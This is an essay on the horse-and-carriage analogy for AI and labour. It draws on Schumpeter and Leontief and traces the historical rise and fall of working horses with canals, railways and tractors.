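# The horse-and-carriage analogy for AI and what it says about institutional change

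## What the horse-and-carriage analogy says

The horse-and-carriage analogy compares artificial intelligence (AI) with the motor vehicle, and today's ways of working with the horse-drawn transport that came before it. Economists, investors and technology writers use it when they argue about how much AI will change work and the rules that govern it. Builders improved the carriage for centuries, but trades, roads and laws stayed much the same. The motor vehicle brought new roads, new kinds of business and new laws, and it replaced working horses. People who apply this history to AI usually conclude that small reforms will fall short, because AI can do work itself as well as help people do it, and that societies will need new institutions, meaning lasting rules or arrangements that shape what people do, such as laws, taxes, employment contracts or a firm's division of work.

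That conclusion rests on two claims, which the analogy does not separate. The reorganisation claim is that a general-purpose technology yields its main gains only when people rebuild work, firms and rules around it. Such technologies, which include steam, electricity and computing, are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. A motor lorry on a rutted track, run by a firm that still plans its day around the stables, does not carry much more than a cart. The replacement claim is that a good enough substitute for a kind of worker ends that worker's paid role, as the engine did for the horse.

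Replacement and reorganisation can each happen without the other. An office manager might replace a bookkeeper with software that reads the same inbox and fills in the same ledgers, and change nothing else. A factory owner might rebuild the factory's layout around a new machine and end up with a larger payroll than before.

They also lead to different politics. If only the reorganisation claim holds, the institutions that need rebuilding are mostly those that govern how work gets done, and people go on living from wages afterwards. If the replacement claim holds for most workers, wages stop being a dependable way of sharing out income, and everything that governments and families have built on wages comes into question. This second prospect lies behind the strongest calls for first-order institutional change, meaning fundamental change in which institutions exist and what they are for, as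 opposed to incremental reform, which adjusts existing institutions and keeps their purpose and structure. (The political scientist Peter Hall used "first-order" the other way round, for the smallest adjustments to policy.)

### Maker, driver or horse

What the analogy predicts for people depends on whom they stand for in the picture, and writers who use it often leave this open.

The analogy can compare workers to carriage makers, whose product went out of use. Even if a maker's workshop closed, other employers still had a use for the maker's labour and judgement, in building car bodies or in another trade. Someone who sees workers this way expects bankruptcies, wasted skills and some bad years for particular towns, followed by other jobs. The natural policies are retraining and help for people who have to move.

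The analogy is more encouraging for drivers. A coachman was paid to steer, judge the road, and look after passengers and goods. A motor van needed the same skills, and its driver could deliver far more in a day. Here the machine is a tool that raises the worker's output. Whether the number of drivers rises or falls depends on how much more transport people buy when it gets cheaper.

People paid for horses almost entirely for their pulling power. Once engines could supply that power on roads and in fields, horses had no related work to move into. The jobs that remain, such as racing and pony rides, tend to require "literally being a horse", as the online essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts it. Workers in the horse's position face non-human labour, meaning a machine that does work that would otherwise need a human and that nobody has to operate.

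The historical event does not quite match the use that people now make of it. The engine replaced one kind of non-human labour with another, and a human drove both the carriage and the car. The history is a warning about human work only if people are compared to the horse rather than the driver. People who find the analogy frightening and people who find it silly disagree mainly about whether that comparison is fair. The answer may differ from person to person, and even for one person. A solicitor drafts standard contracts, persuades anxious clients and owns a share of the firm, and AI may affect those three sources of income quite differently.

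### Schumpeter's mail coaches

An early and much-cited version of the comparison concerns only reorganisation. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (published in German in 1911 and in English in 1934), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter remarked that however many mail coaches one adds, one never gets a railway. He wanted to distinguish growth, in which an economy does more of the same, from development, in which someone combines labour, materials and methods in a new way.

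In the first case firms run on routine. Each one repeats what worked last year, improves it a little and relies on its neighbours to do the same. Schumpeter calls this the circular flow, and argues that new possibilities do not simply enter it as they turn up, because carrying out a "new combination" is a separate kind of act. It takes an entrepreneur, who may own nothing, and credit, which the entrepreneur uses to outbid existing producers for labour and materials already in use elsewhere. New ventures therefore tend to start up beside the old firms instead of growing out of them. Schumpeter noted that stage-coach owners did not, in general, build the railways. Three decades later, in the chapter that made the phrase *Creative Destruction* famous, Schumpeter described the history of transport "from the mail-coach to the airplane" as a history of revolutions.

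This supports a fairly strong form of the reorganisation claim, in which existing firms often fail to make the change. It does not support the replacement claim. The railway threatens the mail-coach company but needs its workers, so Schumpeter's entrepreneur bids for them.

### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for a method of tracing what each industry buys from the others, made both claims in one paper (Leontief 1983). It was the keynote speech at a National Academy of Engineering symposium, according to *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, and was published in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*. The website Fabius Maximus has reprinted the paper.

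Sources disagree about when Leontief first compared workers with horses. The essay on horse employment gives 1966 but cites nothing by Leontief from before 1982. He was writing about automation by September 1952, when *Scientific American* carried his article on whether automatic control would cause widespread technological unemployment. The earliest dated record of the comparison seems to be his testimony to the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress on 9 May 1979, which the magazine *Challenge* printed that autumn as *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, though he may have used it earlier. He already noted a limit of the comparison in that testimony, telling the committee that "humans are not horses", since they can reason and, in a democracy, vote.

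Leontief began his 1983 paper by writing that, to make full use of the electronic chip, economic, social and even cultural institutions would probably have to change as radically as they did in the passage from preindustrial to industrial society. Most of the rest of the paper is about replacement, which he describes step by step.

Leontief argues that for two centuries machines took over physical effort and left people the job of guiding the machines. That job grew more demanding, so employers wanted more labour, and competition for it pushed wages up. Families took part of the gain as free time. The average working week in the United States fell from over 70 hours to 42 in the century before the Second World War, which Leontief describes as a kind of voluntary technological unemployment. Computers differ from earlier machines because they take over the guiding as well. A machine can in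 principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, so the human role as "the most important factor of production is bound to diminish", as the horse's role in farming did when tractors came.

Leontief disputes economists' usual assurance that displaced workers will find jobs in another industry, perhaps after retraining. He argues that this is no more a general truth than the claim that horses who lost their places on farms and roads must have found other productive employment. Lower wages can delay replacement, just as a farmer can put off buying a tractor by cutting his horses' oats, but tractors keep improving and the ration can fall only so far. Services will absorb workers for a time, since richer people spend more on them, but that shift slows once services make up most of the economy, and computers are moving into services as well.

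The argument depends most on the step about instructions, to which Leontief makes an exception. He thought machines could not replace "creative imagination", but added that only a few outstanding people make a living by it.

Leontief predicts a change on the scale of industrialisation, but his remedies are milder than that suggests, and a good part of them would expand existing arrangements. He proposes spreading the remaining work through shorter weeks, longer holidays, later entry into the labour force and earlier retirement, and topping up wages with transfers from outside the market. He notes that the United States was already making such transfers through social security, unemployment insurance and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. He also says that new institutions would be necessary and that the work ethic would have to loosen.

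Leontief's least conventional idea from these years concerns ownership. A 1982 article, quoted at length by the blog Conversable Economist, describes a prosperous farm family in Iowa. Fifty years earlier the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week and earned what amounted to wages. By 1982 machines did most of the work, and the family lived better because it owned them and collected their earnings. In the analogy, the family corresponds to the farmer who bought the tractor, rather than to the driver or the horse. Conversable Economist objects that about nine in ten of the family's neighbours had left farming by then, so the transition was painless only for those who kept their land.

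### Demand, upkeep and the price of oats

These arguments rest on two standard ideas from labour economics. One covers the driver's case, in which a tool makes each worker more productive. It depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one per cent.

Suppose that 100 workers produce 100 units of something a day, and a new tool doubles what each can make. If labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and competition passes the saving on to customers, the price halves. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, sales rise by a factor of 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.83. Making 283 units at two per worker takes about 141 workers, 41 per cent more than before. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by a factor of only 1.41, and making 141 units takes about 71 workers, 29 per cent fewer than before. Employment grows when the elasticity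 is above one and shrinks when it is below one, so the effect of a labour-saving tool on employment can't be predicted from the tool alone.

All this assumes that each unit still takes some human work. If a machine makes the units alone, sales can triple without providing any work for people. Leontief's example of a telephone exchange shows how badly the usual measure of productivity, output per worker, handles this difference. As automatic switchboards replace operators, calls per operator rise, and when the last operator leaves, the figure becomes infinite. Harvest per horse likewise rose steadily while tractors were replacing horses on farms.

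An owner has a reason to keep a horse only while its value of marginal product exceeds its upkeep cost. The value of marginal product is the market value of the extra output from one more worker, animal or machine. The upkeep cost is the cost of keeping a worker or animal working, which for a horse means feed, shelter and care.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* works through an example. A farmer with one horse and one tractor has three acres to plough each day. In a day, the horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). The tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Without the horse, the tractor ploughs all three acres and has time left to haul 20 ton-miles for paying customers. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time to haul 30. So the horse is worth 10 ton-miles a day.

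Suppose haulage pays 10 cents a ton-mile and the horse brings in a dollar a day. If it costs 80 cents a day to keep, the farmer keeps it. Then more tractors enter the haulage trade and the rate drops to 6 cents. The horse ploughs as well as before, and the farmer would still rather plough the acre with it than with the tractor, but it now brings in 60 cents a day and still costs 80 to keep. Economists would say that the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, because ploughing an acre means giving up 5 ton-miles of haulage if the horse does it and 10 if the tractor does. That advantage ensures there is always something useful for the horse to do, but not that the work will earn enough to cover its keep.

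The same comparison is harder to make for people, because nobody has a fixed daily ration, and minimum wages, benefits and family support all affect how low a wage a person will or may accept. Leontief thought there was little room to cut real wages. A person whose work no longer covers the cost of living also has legal rights, a vote and perhaps some savings. Leontief joked in the 1983 paper that the 20 million unemployed horses would have got a very different settlement if they could have joined the Republicans or the Democrats.

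### Faster horses and horseless carriages

Most current uses of the analogy in the technology industry are about reorganisation. The best known is the line credited to Henry Ford, that if he had asked people what they wanted, they would have said faster horses. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* calls it widely circulated but probably apocryphal. People quote it to argue that customers describe the future in terms of what they already have, and it works for that purpose whoever said it.

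The Cosmos essay applies the line to the popular idea of AI as a drop-in worker. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. A drop-in worker is an AI agent that does a human job through the same screens, messages and procedures, without any redesign of the workplace. The essay suggests that this worker, which many people see as the most radical prospect AI offers, may turn out to be the faster horse, an old role filled by something quicker. For example, a drop-in worker launching a software feature would write the code, check it and document it in sequence, as a freelancer would. A group of specialised agents could draft the design, probe it for security flaws and check it against regional data laws all at once, so the group would resemble a set of small organisations more than a single employee.

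Cosmos also gives the best reason for doubt. Permissions, accountability, compliance and budgets in existing firms all favour putting agents into current workflows over redesigning them. Even if the drop-in worker is only a faster horse as a picture of how firms will operate, it could still replace the person whose job it does. The two claims are in tension here because the version of AI that needs the least reorganisation is the one that replaces workers most directly.

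In the essay *AI Horseless Carriages*, Pete Koomen (2025), a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, makes the narrower complaint that many AI applications are bad because they copy old ways of building software. The term comes from early motor cars that borrowed their form from carriages. The essay illustrates the type with a design for a steam carriage from 1803, which the blogger lennxa reproduces. Koomen's main example is Google's email service, Gmail. The education writer Stephen Downes (2025) quotes Koomen's diagnosis that the Gmail team added AI to "the email client they already had" and did not ask what an email client designed around AI would look like.

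Koomen would instead let users write the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave. According to Slashdot's summary of the essay, Koomen wants email tools that sort, prioritise and draft by each user's own rules. The user is the driver, or perhaps the passenger, and gets time back because the software takes over disliked chores. The essay is about product design, so it reasonably leaves out what happens to someone whose whole job consists of such chores. Its use of "horseless carriage" is therefore not evidence about employment in either direction.

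### What evidence would count

The reorganisation claim predicts that firms with the same technology will get different results. Suppose two insurers buy the same AI system. One keeps its existing procedures, while the other makes complementary investments, meaning the spending on skills, layout, software and procedures without which a new technology yields little. If the second insurer gains far more, and the same thing happens across many industries, that would support the claim. If firms get most of the benefit by putting agents into existing jobs, that would count against it. Slow early returns are weak evidence either way, because we would expect them both if firms had not yet reorganised and if the technology were not very good.

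The replacement claim is harder to test, because coachmen, carriage makers and horses all lost work, so job losses in one trade are compatible with casting workers as any of the three. Only the horses found no other work, so the evidence has to cover the whole economy. Autor and Salomons (2017) open *Robocalypse Now* with Leontief's sentence about horses and tractors, then test the claim using data on 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. Employment fell in industries where productivity rose, as Leontief would have expected. Total employment in each country generally grew, because rising productivity raised incomes and people spent the money in other industries. This is good evidence against the replacement claim for those decades, but Autor and Salomons say it cannot show that the next technology will have the same effect.

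A fall in working hours and real wages in many industries at once, while total output kept growing, would support the claim. A fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, would support it more weakly. Autor and Salomons report that the share has dropped in many countries, perhaps since the 1990s, and that economists disagree about whether the cause is machines or a few dominant firms. The strongest evidence would probably be new lines of business opening with AI agents in nearly all the jobs from the first day. People whose tasks went to machines have so far found other tasks that machines could not do. Such openings would show that this was becoming harder, and might do so well before unemployment figures rose.

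The history of horses is a reason not to rely too heavily on the employment record. The number of horses in England kept rising throughout the railway century, and a statistician in 1900 with excellent data on horses and machines would have found little reason to worry about their future.

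## How horses kept their work through a century of new machines and then lost it

The number of horses in Britain rose from just over a million in 1811 to more than 3 million in 1901, according to the National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War*. During those ninety years engineers finished the canal network, built the railways and put steam engines into mills and mines. Britain's human population also roughly tripled, so the number of horses per person stayed about the same. Within another sixty years working horses had almost disappeared from both Britain and the United States. Canals and railways each replaced horses in a few jobs but created more work for them in others. The internal combustion engine also replaced horses in only a few jobs at first, but over about thirty years its makers adapted it to do the rest.

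### Canals and railways

A horse can move almost 50 times as much in a boat as in a cart on old-fashioned roads, according to the Canal & River Trust, a charity that looks after canals in England and Wales. Satchell's *Navigable waterways and the economy of England and Wales* reproduces a table of typical loads for a single horse: 0.625 tons by wagon on a soft road, 2 tons on a macadam road of compacted stone, 30 tons by barge on a narrow canal and 50 tons on a broad one. The Trust's figure fits the comparison between a narrow canal and a soft road, where the ratio is 48 to 1. The load on a broad canal is 80 times that on a soft road and 25 times that on a macadam one.

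If each horse moves 48 times as much, traffic on a route has to grow 48-fold to keep the same number of horses at work there. Few routes can have grown that much, and Satchell's evidence is mostly about horses moving to other jobs. The paper quotes Parkinson, who wrote in 1811 that canals helped agriculture by keeping farmers' horses free for the fields. Canals also made new trade possible. Merchants could not sell coal at a profit if it had to go more than fifteen miles by road, and by 1835 England and Wales had about 4,000 miles of navigable water to carry it. Goods sent by boat still needed carts at the end of the trip. In 1782 the agricultural writer William Marshall described a load of chalk marl, a soil improver, that went 48 miles by river because this was cheaper than seven or eight miles by road, and then went the last half mile by cart.

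The railways were a harder test, since a locomotive needed no horse. Before the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in September 1830, 22 regular coaches and about seven occasional extras ran between the two towns, with room for 688 people a day. These figures come from the Annual Register for 1832, reprinted in The Peel Web's *The benefits of railways*. The train cut the inside fare from ten shillings to five and the journey from four hours to an hour and three quarters, and it carried an average of 1,070 people a day. Eighteen months after the line opened, one coach still ran, mainly for parcels. The history blog post *A horse-drawn society* (2008) counts four coaches in early 1831 and dates the last one to 1833, which may be a year too late.

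Towns that had depended on passing coaches did badly. Doncaster had 258 coach, wagon and post horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, five years after the railway arrived, and property there lost between 25 and 30 per cent of its value.

In 1839 George Sherman, who owned a large coach business, expected the new omnibuses and cabs to employ at least as many horses as the long-distance coaches had. He was right, because people and goods still had to get to and from the railway stations. The social historian F. M. L. Thompson, who called Victorian England a horse-drawn society in a 1970 article, compared railways without carts to stranded whales. He estimated that horse-drawn road traffic grew three- or fourfold, and noted that road transport employed more than twice as many people as the railways until after 1891.

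The common claim that the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901 is based on head counts for Britain, which *A horse-drawn society* gives without a source. Horses in commercial passenger transport rose from 103,000 to 464,000, and horses pulling freight rose from 161,000 to 702,000. The combined total in 1901 was 4.4 times the 1851 total, slightly above Thompson's range.

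Demand could grow that much because so many people had never paid for transport. A survey of London in 1854 found 88,000 people going to work by omnibus, 54,000 by suburban train and 400,000 on foot. Each omnibus needed 11 horses a day, so people who switched from walking to the omnibus made more work for horses. In the terms of the earlier section, demand for short trips was elastic and each trip still needed horses. Prices fit this account. The London and South Western Railway paid £54 17s in 1872 for a type of horse that had cost it £44 10s five years before, a rise of 23 per cent. If horses had been multiplying only because they were cheap to breed, their price would have fallen.

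Railway companies themselves became the country's largest users of horses, according to Historic England's *Dray horses at the 'Mint Stables', Paddington Station, Westminster, London*. They needed horses to make deliveries and to shunt wagons around goods yards.

The number of horses and mules in the United States also rose, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.5 million in 1910, according to figures from the historian Ann Norton Greene cited by The Victorian Web, an academic site on the period. The site also cites Ralph Turvey for a rise in London from 11,000 horses in 1800 to 200,000 in 1900, and quotes Greene's description of a "symbiosis between steam and horses".

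But the growth was uneven. The agricultural returns on Vision of Britain, a historical statistics site, show 940,000 horses at work on British farms in 1871 and 1.09 million in 1901, an increase of only 16 per cent. Most of the new jobs for horses in Britain were on the streets, where motor vehicles arrived first.

### Town horses went first

The number of American horses off the farm fell by 89 per cent in fifteen years, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). The cars, lorries and electric trams that replaced them needed good roads or rails, which towns had or could build. They also needed new laws and industries, which the next section describes. The number of horses and mules on farms was still rising for much of this time, and peaked at 26.7 million in 1918.

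Other users kept their horses longer. In the First World War Britain bought 429,000 horses and 275,000 mules from the United States, according to the historian David Edgerton (2008). The German army, which people remember for its tanks, had 590,000 horses in 1939. British railway companies, which presumably understood engines well, owned 27,826 horses in 1913 and still had 9,077 in 1945. They retired the last one in 1967, according to *The Fall of the Railway Horse* (2016).

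### From ploughing to every job on the farm

Farmers had been able to plough by steam since the 1870s, but few did. Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, count about 58,000 steam traction engines and 2,500 petrol tractors built in the United States before 1910. These machines were so heavy that farmers could use them only for threshing and ploughing, and only where the ground was hard and dry. The early petrol tractors weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. Meanwhile, breeders were producing heavier and stronger farm horses.

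Tractors then got smaller. The Bull of 1913 was the first truly small and agile one, and in 1917 Ford brought out the Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor. Within a few years the Fordson made up three quarters of American tractor sales. In January 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395.

The Fordson could pull the ploughs, harrows and combines that grain farmers already had, but it sat too low to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton without wrecking the crop. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2017) cites a 1922 study which found that a tractor of this type could do 77 per cent of the field operations in raising common grains but only 38 per cent in row crops. According to the study, tending the corn took four to six horses, and five or six could work the entire farm, so a farmer who bought a tractor would still be feeding nearly the whole team. Another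 observer that year estimated that about 6 per cent of Corn Belt farms had a tractor.

International Harvester, a maker of farm machinery, had been trying to design a tractor for row crops since about 1919. In 1921 its executives voted to stop funding the work, but it continued with special funds that the company's president had set aside. The company made 214 prototypes of the resulting tractor, the Farmall, in 1924 and began commercial production in 1925. The Farmall stood high off the ground, and the farmer could adjust the width between its wheels to suit the rows. It also had a power take-off, a shaft that carries power from the engine to the machine in tow, so a harvester no longer had to draw power from its own rolling wheels.

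Tractors took over more of the horse's work in the 1930s. Farmers had kept horses for hauling, partly because steel wheels shook tractors badly enough to damage them. Rubber tyres, which Allis-Chalmers introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling and for travelling between distant fields, and in some uses raised their pulling efficiency by as much as half. By 1938, 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. Better air filters also made tractors more reliable. Roy Bainer, an early adopter who became a leading agricultural engineer, recalled that without them an engine lost power and needed its valves redone within a year. General-purpose designs like the Farmall rose from 38 per cent of tractor sales in 1935 to 85 per cent in 1940. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

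Gross uses this history to distinguish a technology's scale, the share of possible users who have adopted it for its existing uses, from its scope, the number of uses it has. Studies of new technology usually don't separate the two. If scope matters most, tractors should have spread first where early models could do the work, and elsewhere only after the design changed.

County returns from the US Census of Agriculture show this pattern in the Midwest. Between 1925 and 1930, each extra percentage point of a county's farmland in wheat was associated with an extra 0.4 percentage points of tractor adoption, while the share in corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940, adoption was associated with the share in corn and no longer with the share in wheat. In the 1940s tractors spread to counties that grew little of either and mostly raised hay. Gross found that farm size, local prices, dealer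 networks, farm finances, relief payments and the spread of hybrid corn did not explain the sequence.

The main rival explanation is that farmers lacked money. The historian Sally Clarke argued that Corn Belt farmers in the 1920s could not raise the cash or credit for tractors they would have profited from, and that New Deal price supports and loans then allowed them to buy. A lack of credit probably held some farmers back. But farmers in the Dakotas were among the first to buy tractors, at a time when wheat prices had collapsed and foreclosure rates were near 50 per cent, and it is hard to see why credit would have stopped farmers in Iowa but not in the Dakotas.

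Using state data from 1920 to 1959, Olmstead and Rhode estimate that larger farms account for about 8 per cent of the rise in tractor adoption, and cheaper tractors and fuel relative to farm wages for another 22 per cent. Most of the rest is change over time common to all states. They attribute this largely to better tractors and to farmers learning about them, though it may also include the effects of other causes.

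Gross also suggests why the general-purpose tractor came second. Manufacturers develop the features that pay soonest, which are those that work with equipment already on farms. Much of the benefit of a general-purpose tractor goes to other firms, which can sell new implements for it, so its maker has too little reason to invest. Gross estimates that if the early models had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat country, Midwestern adoption in 1930 would have been 25.7 per cent higher, and the extra tractors would have saved labour equal to about a tenth of the region's farm employment. On this account, horses kept working in the corn fields through the 1920s partly because of how a few companies spent their research budgets.

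### Horses and tractors on the same farm

In 1940, more than twenty years after the Fordson, 53 per cent of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Another 18.6 per cent had both, and only 4.5 per cent had a tractor and no animals. By 1954 the shares were 17.4, 20.4 and 37.6 per cent. (The remaining quarter or so had neither, and many of those farms probably hired a neighbour with a tractor.)

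Tractors and horses overlapped partly because the tractor did the ploughing and the horses did the jobs it could not. Sentiment also played a part. Many farmers let old animals live out their lives, so only 6 per cent of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

Olmstead and Rhode's main explanation is that tractors pushed down the price of horses, which kept the yearly cost of a team close to that of a tractor. Economists had taken the similar costs as a sign that the horse remained competitive, but their studies used horse prices that had already fallen. Because horses live for many years, their number cannot shrink quickly, so when farmers want fewer of them the price drops until someone is willing to keep them. By 1925 the real price of a mature horse was less than half what it had been in 1915. Feed got cheaper too.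 The similar costs showed that the market for horses was adjusting to lower demand, so they were not evidence that horses would keep their work.

Cheap horses also slowed the adoption of tractors where they were still rare. In 1925 only 1.3 per cent of farms in the states from Kentucky to Mississippi had a tractor, but horse prices there had halved in five years because farms and cities further north were getting rid of their animals. Caterpillar's dealers in California accepted horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South to keep them off the local market.

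To date when farmers gave up on the horse, Olmstead and Rhode treat the change as a capital-replacement problem. They ask which kind of power people bought when they needed more, or when the old kind wore out. The answer depends on the ratio between the price of a grown horse and the cost of rearing a colt to working age, which they were tempted to call "Dobbin's q". Economists use a similar ratio for companies, Tobin's q, which compares the market price of an asset with the cost of making another one. When such a ratio falls below one, nobody gains by producing more of the asset.

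The ratio is based on a 1912 government survey of what colts cost to raise, updated using the prices of grain, hay, labour, land and credit. In a comparison with the number of colts born each year from 1914 to 1960, a lasting 10 per cent fall in the ratio led, over about three years, to a fall of between 6.8 and 9.2 per cent in the share of colts among working stock. Breeders reacted quickly. In six important breeding states the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by two thirds ten years later. By 1931 the Department of Agriculture was warning that farmers were breeding only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to maintain the stock. The average age of working animals rose from 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935.

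From the mid-1920s, horses and mules made up only 15 to 30 per cent of new investment in farm power, except at the bottom of the Depression, but they still supplied 60 per cent of the power in use in 1930. The change was visible in prices and stud registers by about 1920, but anyone judging by the number of horses at work would have dated it about fifteen years too late. Even so, *Mule South to Tractor South* (Ellenberg 2007) describes a common belief that mules would remain part of southern farming for a long time.

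### Why cheaper feed did not save the horse

The fall in feed prices makes the horse's decline puzzling, because feed was the largest expense in keeping a horse. Every horse that left a farm freed about three acres of cropland, which added to the supply of hay and oats for the rest. If horses became cheaper to keep as machines spread, their numbers might have leveled off.

The horse in the earlier example cost 80 cents a day to keep and, by ploughing one acre, freed the tractor for 10 ton-miles of haulage a day. With haulage at 6 cents a ton-mile, it lost 20 cents a day. Suppose that half of its upkeep is feed and that the price of feed halves. Upkeep falls to 60 cents and the horse breaks even, but only until the price of haulage falls further. At 5 cents a ton-mile it loses 10 cents a day. If the other 40 cents of upkeep stay fixed, the horse would lose money at any haulage price below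 4 cents, even if its feed were free.

A horse can earn its keep and still not be worth replacing. With haulage at 6.5 cents, the horse earns 5 cents a day more than it costs, so the farmer keeps it. But that comes to about $18 a year. If a colt costs $200 to rear, ten years of work will not pay that back, so a sensible farmer does not breed a replacement. Dobbin's q captures this condition, which seems to have applied to most American horses during the 1920s and 1930s.

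Better tractors reduced the value of horses even when the price of haulage stayed the same. If a new tractor ploughs ten acres a day instead of five, a horse that ploughs one acre saves a tenth of a day of tractor time instead of a fifth, which is enough to haul 5 ton-miles instead of 10. The horse is then worth half as much, although it ploughs as well as before.

Apart from feed, much of the upkeep of horses was human time. The Department of Agriculture estimated that American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules in 1944. A newspaper item from that year, *Less Horses*, reports 9.33 million horses and 3.56 million mules on farms in January, or about 61 hours of care per animal. A team of six therefore took over nine forty-hour weeks a year, not counting fieldwork. Horses needed stabling and daily care even when idle, whereas a tractor in a shed burned no fuel. This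 labour became more expensive as farm wages rose relative to the price of tractors and petrol.

Farmers were shortest of time in the ploughing season, and this could matter more than cost. A two-horse team might plough an acre more cheaply than a small tractor but finish fewer acres before the season ended. With a tractor, the same family could work more land and earn more in total, even if each acre cost more. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had taken on extra land, 120 acres on average. In the Dakotas, 44 per cent of tractor owners had done so, adding an average of 139 acres. Owners also ploughed for their neighbours for pay, and at least 40 per cent of tractors did some of this work in the years around the First World War. Farmers already used land rental and contract ploughing, and they expanded both to make their tractors profitable.

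The price of horse feed could fall only so far, because farmers could switch land from oats to wheat or dairy grazing if people would pay more for bread and milk. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, who uses the horse to argue about the dangers of AI, puts this competition for land at the centre of his account. People were fond of horses, and still keep them as pets, but not fond enough to keep using so much land to feed them. The land no longer needed for feed also pushed down the prices of the crops that horses helped to grow, so a fall in the value of the horse's work partly offset the savings from cheaper feed.

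### Which peak, and how far the fall

Writers date the peak of the American horse population anywhere from 1910 to 1920 and put its size between 21 and 27 million. They disagree almost entirely because they count different things.

| What the figure covers (United States) | Highest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Horses on farms | 21.4 million, 1915 | *Less Horses* |
| Mules on farms | 5.9 million, 1925 | *Less Horses* |
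| Horses and mules on farms | 26.7 million, 1918 | Olmstead and Rhode |
| Farm horses and mules aged three or over | 20.7 million, 1923 | Olmstead and Rhode |
| Horses off farms | 3.45 million, 1910 | Olmstead and Rhode |

The number of mules kept growing for ten years after horses began to decline, because the cotton South mechanised late, so the combined total peaked between the two. The number of working-age animals peaked later than the combined total, because colts from the last good breeding years were still growing up. Greene's figure of 27.5 million for 1910 probably includes animals in towns, which would explain why it is higher than the farm peak of 26.7 million in 1918. Subtracting Olmstead and Rhode's 3.45 million off-farm horses leaves about 24 million. Counting both town and farm animals for 1918 would give a peak of around 29 million.

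The size of the fall also depends on which animals and years are compared. The federal farm census table *Horses and Mules* lists 7.6 million on farms in 1950 and just under 3 million in 1959, which are 71 and 89 per cent below the 1918 peak. Measuring the 1959 figure against the 21.4 million peak for horses alone gives a fall of 86 per cent, but the 1959 figure includes mules and that peak does not. By January 1999 the country's total had risen to 5.3 million horses and other equines, almost all for recreation, so a comparison with today understates how completely the working animal disappeared.

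The total number of horses in Britain is usually said to have peaked in 1901, but the number pulling freight was still rising in 1911, when it reached 832,000. British farm horses declined more slowly than horses in American towns and numbered 784,000 in 1931, 28 per cent fewer than in 1901.

Demand for pulling power on American farms grew more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960, though the area of harvested cropland was roughly the same in both years. Farms had 19.5 million horsepower available in 1910, nearly all of it from animals, and 89.3 million in 1960, of which animals supplied 3 million. Demand for transport had also grown in Victorian Britain, but this time machines met all of the growth.

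### The land and the people behind the horse

At the peak in 1915, American farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules, more than a quarter of the cropland they harvested. Of this, 79 million acres fed farm animals and 14 million fed those in towns and mines. Edgerton gives a third of farmland, perhaps because that figure includes grazing, which took about another 80 million acres around 1910. By 1960, feed took only 5 million acres of cropland. Olmstead and Rhode think the extra output from the freed land almost certainly depressed farm prices between the wars and added to the pressure for the government support programmes that followed.

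The tractor also saved human labour. For the years up to 1944, Olmstead and Rhode use the Department of Agriculture's estimate that farmers spent 940 million fewer hours a year on fieldwork than in 1917–1921, and 760 million fewer on caring for animals. For the years after 1944, they made their own estimate. At 1944 rates of work per acre, preparing and tending the main crops in 1959 would have taken 1.55 billion more hours than it did. They credit the tractor with three quarters of that saving and with none of the hours saved at harvest, when combines and cotton pickers did much of the work. Adding the further saving on horse care and subtracting the extra time spent repairing tractors gives 1.74 billion hours.

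The two steps together come to 3.44 billion hours a year by 1960. At 2,000 hours a worker, this is the labour of about 1.72 million people, equal to 24 per cent of farm employment in that year and 27 per cent of its decline since 1910. The figure is cautious because it leaves out about 1.1 billion hours a year that farmers had stopped spending on growing feed by 1944, and the more generous assumptions for the later period would add another 0.9 billion.

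From this they estimate how many farms disappeared because of the tractor. American farms had about 1.8 workers each in 1960, and the ratio had stayed between 1.7 and 2.1 for fifty years. Dividing 1.72 million workers by 1.8 gives roughly 956,000 more farms without the tractor, which would have made the average farm 239 acres instead of 297. This estimate is shakier than the previous one because it assumes that the ratio would have held if the country had still farmed with horses.

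Steckel and White estimate that still farming with the power of 1910 would have cost the United States $29.2 billion in 1954, or 8 per cent of national output. The figure is large partly because they count self-propelled combines and corn pickers as products of the tractor. They also say that mechanisation moved more than eight million people from farms into other jobs, a change that horses could not make.

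## How work, business and law changed around the automobile

Events often happened in a different order from the popular story, in which the car arrived, the old laws and businesses could not cope with it, and people built new ones. Governments treated the first motor vehicles as a kind of carriage and stretched existing rules to cover them, and cyclists were campaigning for better roads before there were cars to use them. The purpose of the law changed in only a few areas, most clearly over who could use the street, and organised groups worked hard for those changes. The story fits factories better and American suburbs fairly well, although the highways that drew people out of city centres came half a century after the first cars.

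### A kind of carriage

The Locomotives on Highways Act of 1896, which opened British roads to cars, classed light motor vehicles as carriages under existing law. Motorists therefore had to follow the same rules as coachmen on keeping left and driving "furiously". The act also exempted them from the rules for steam traction engines, which since 1865 had needed someone walking in front, at first with a red flag.

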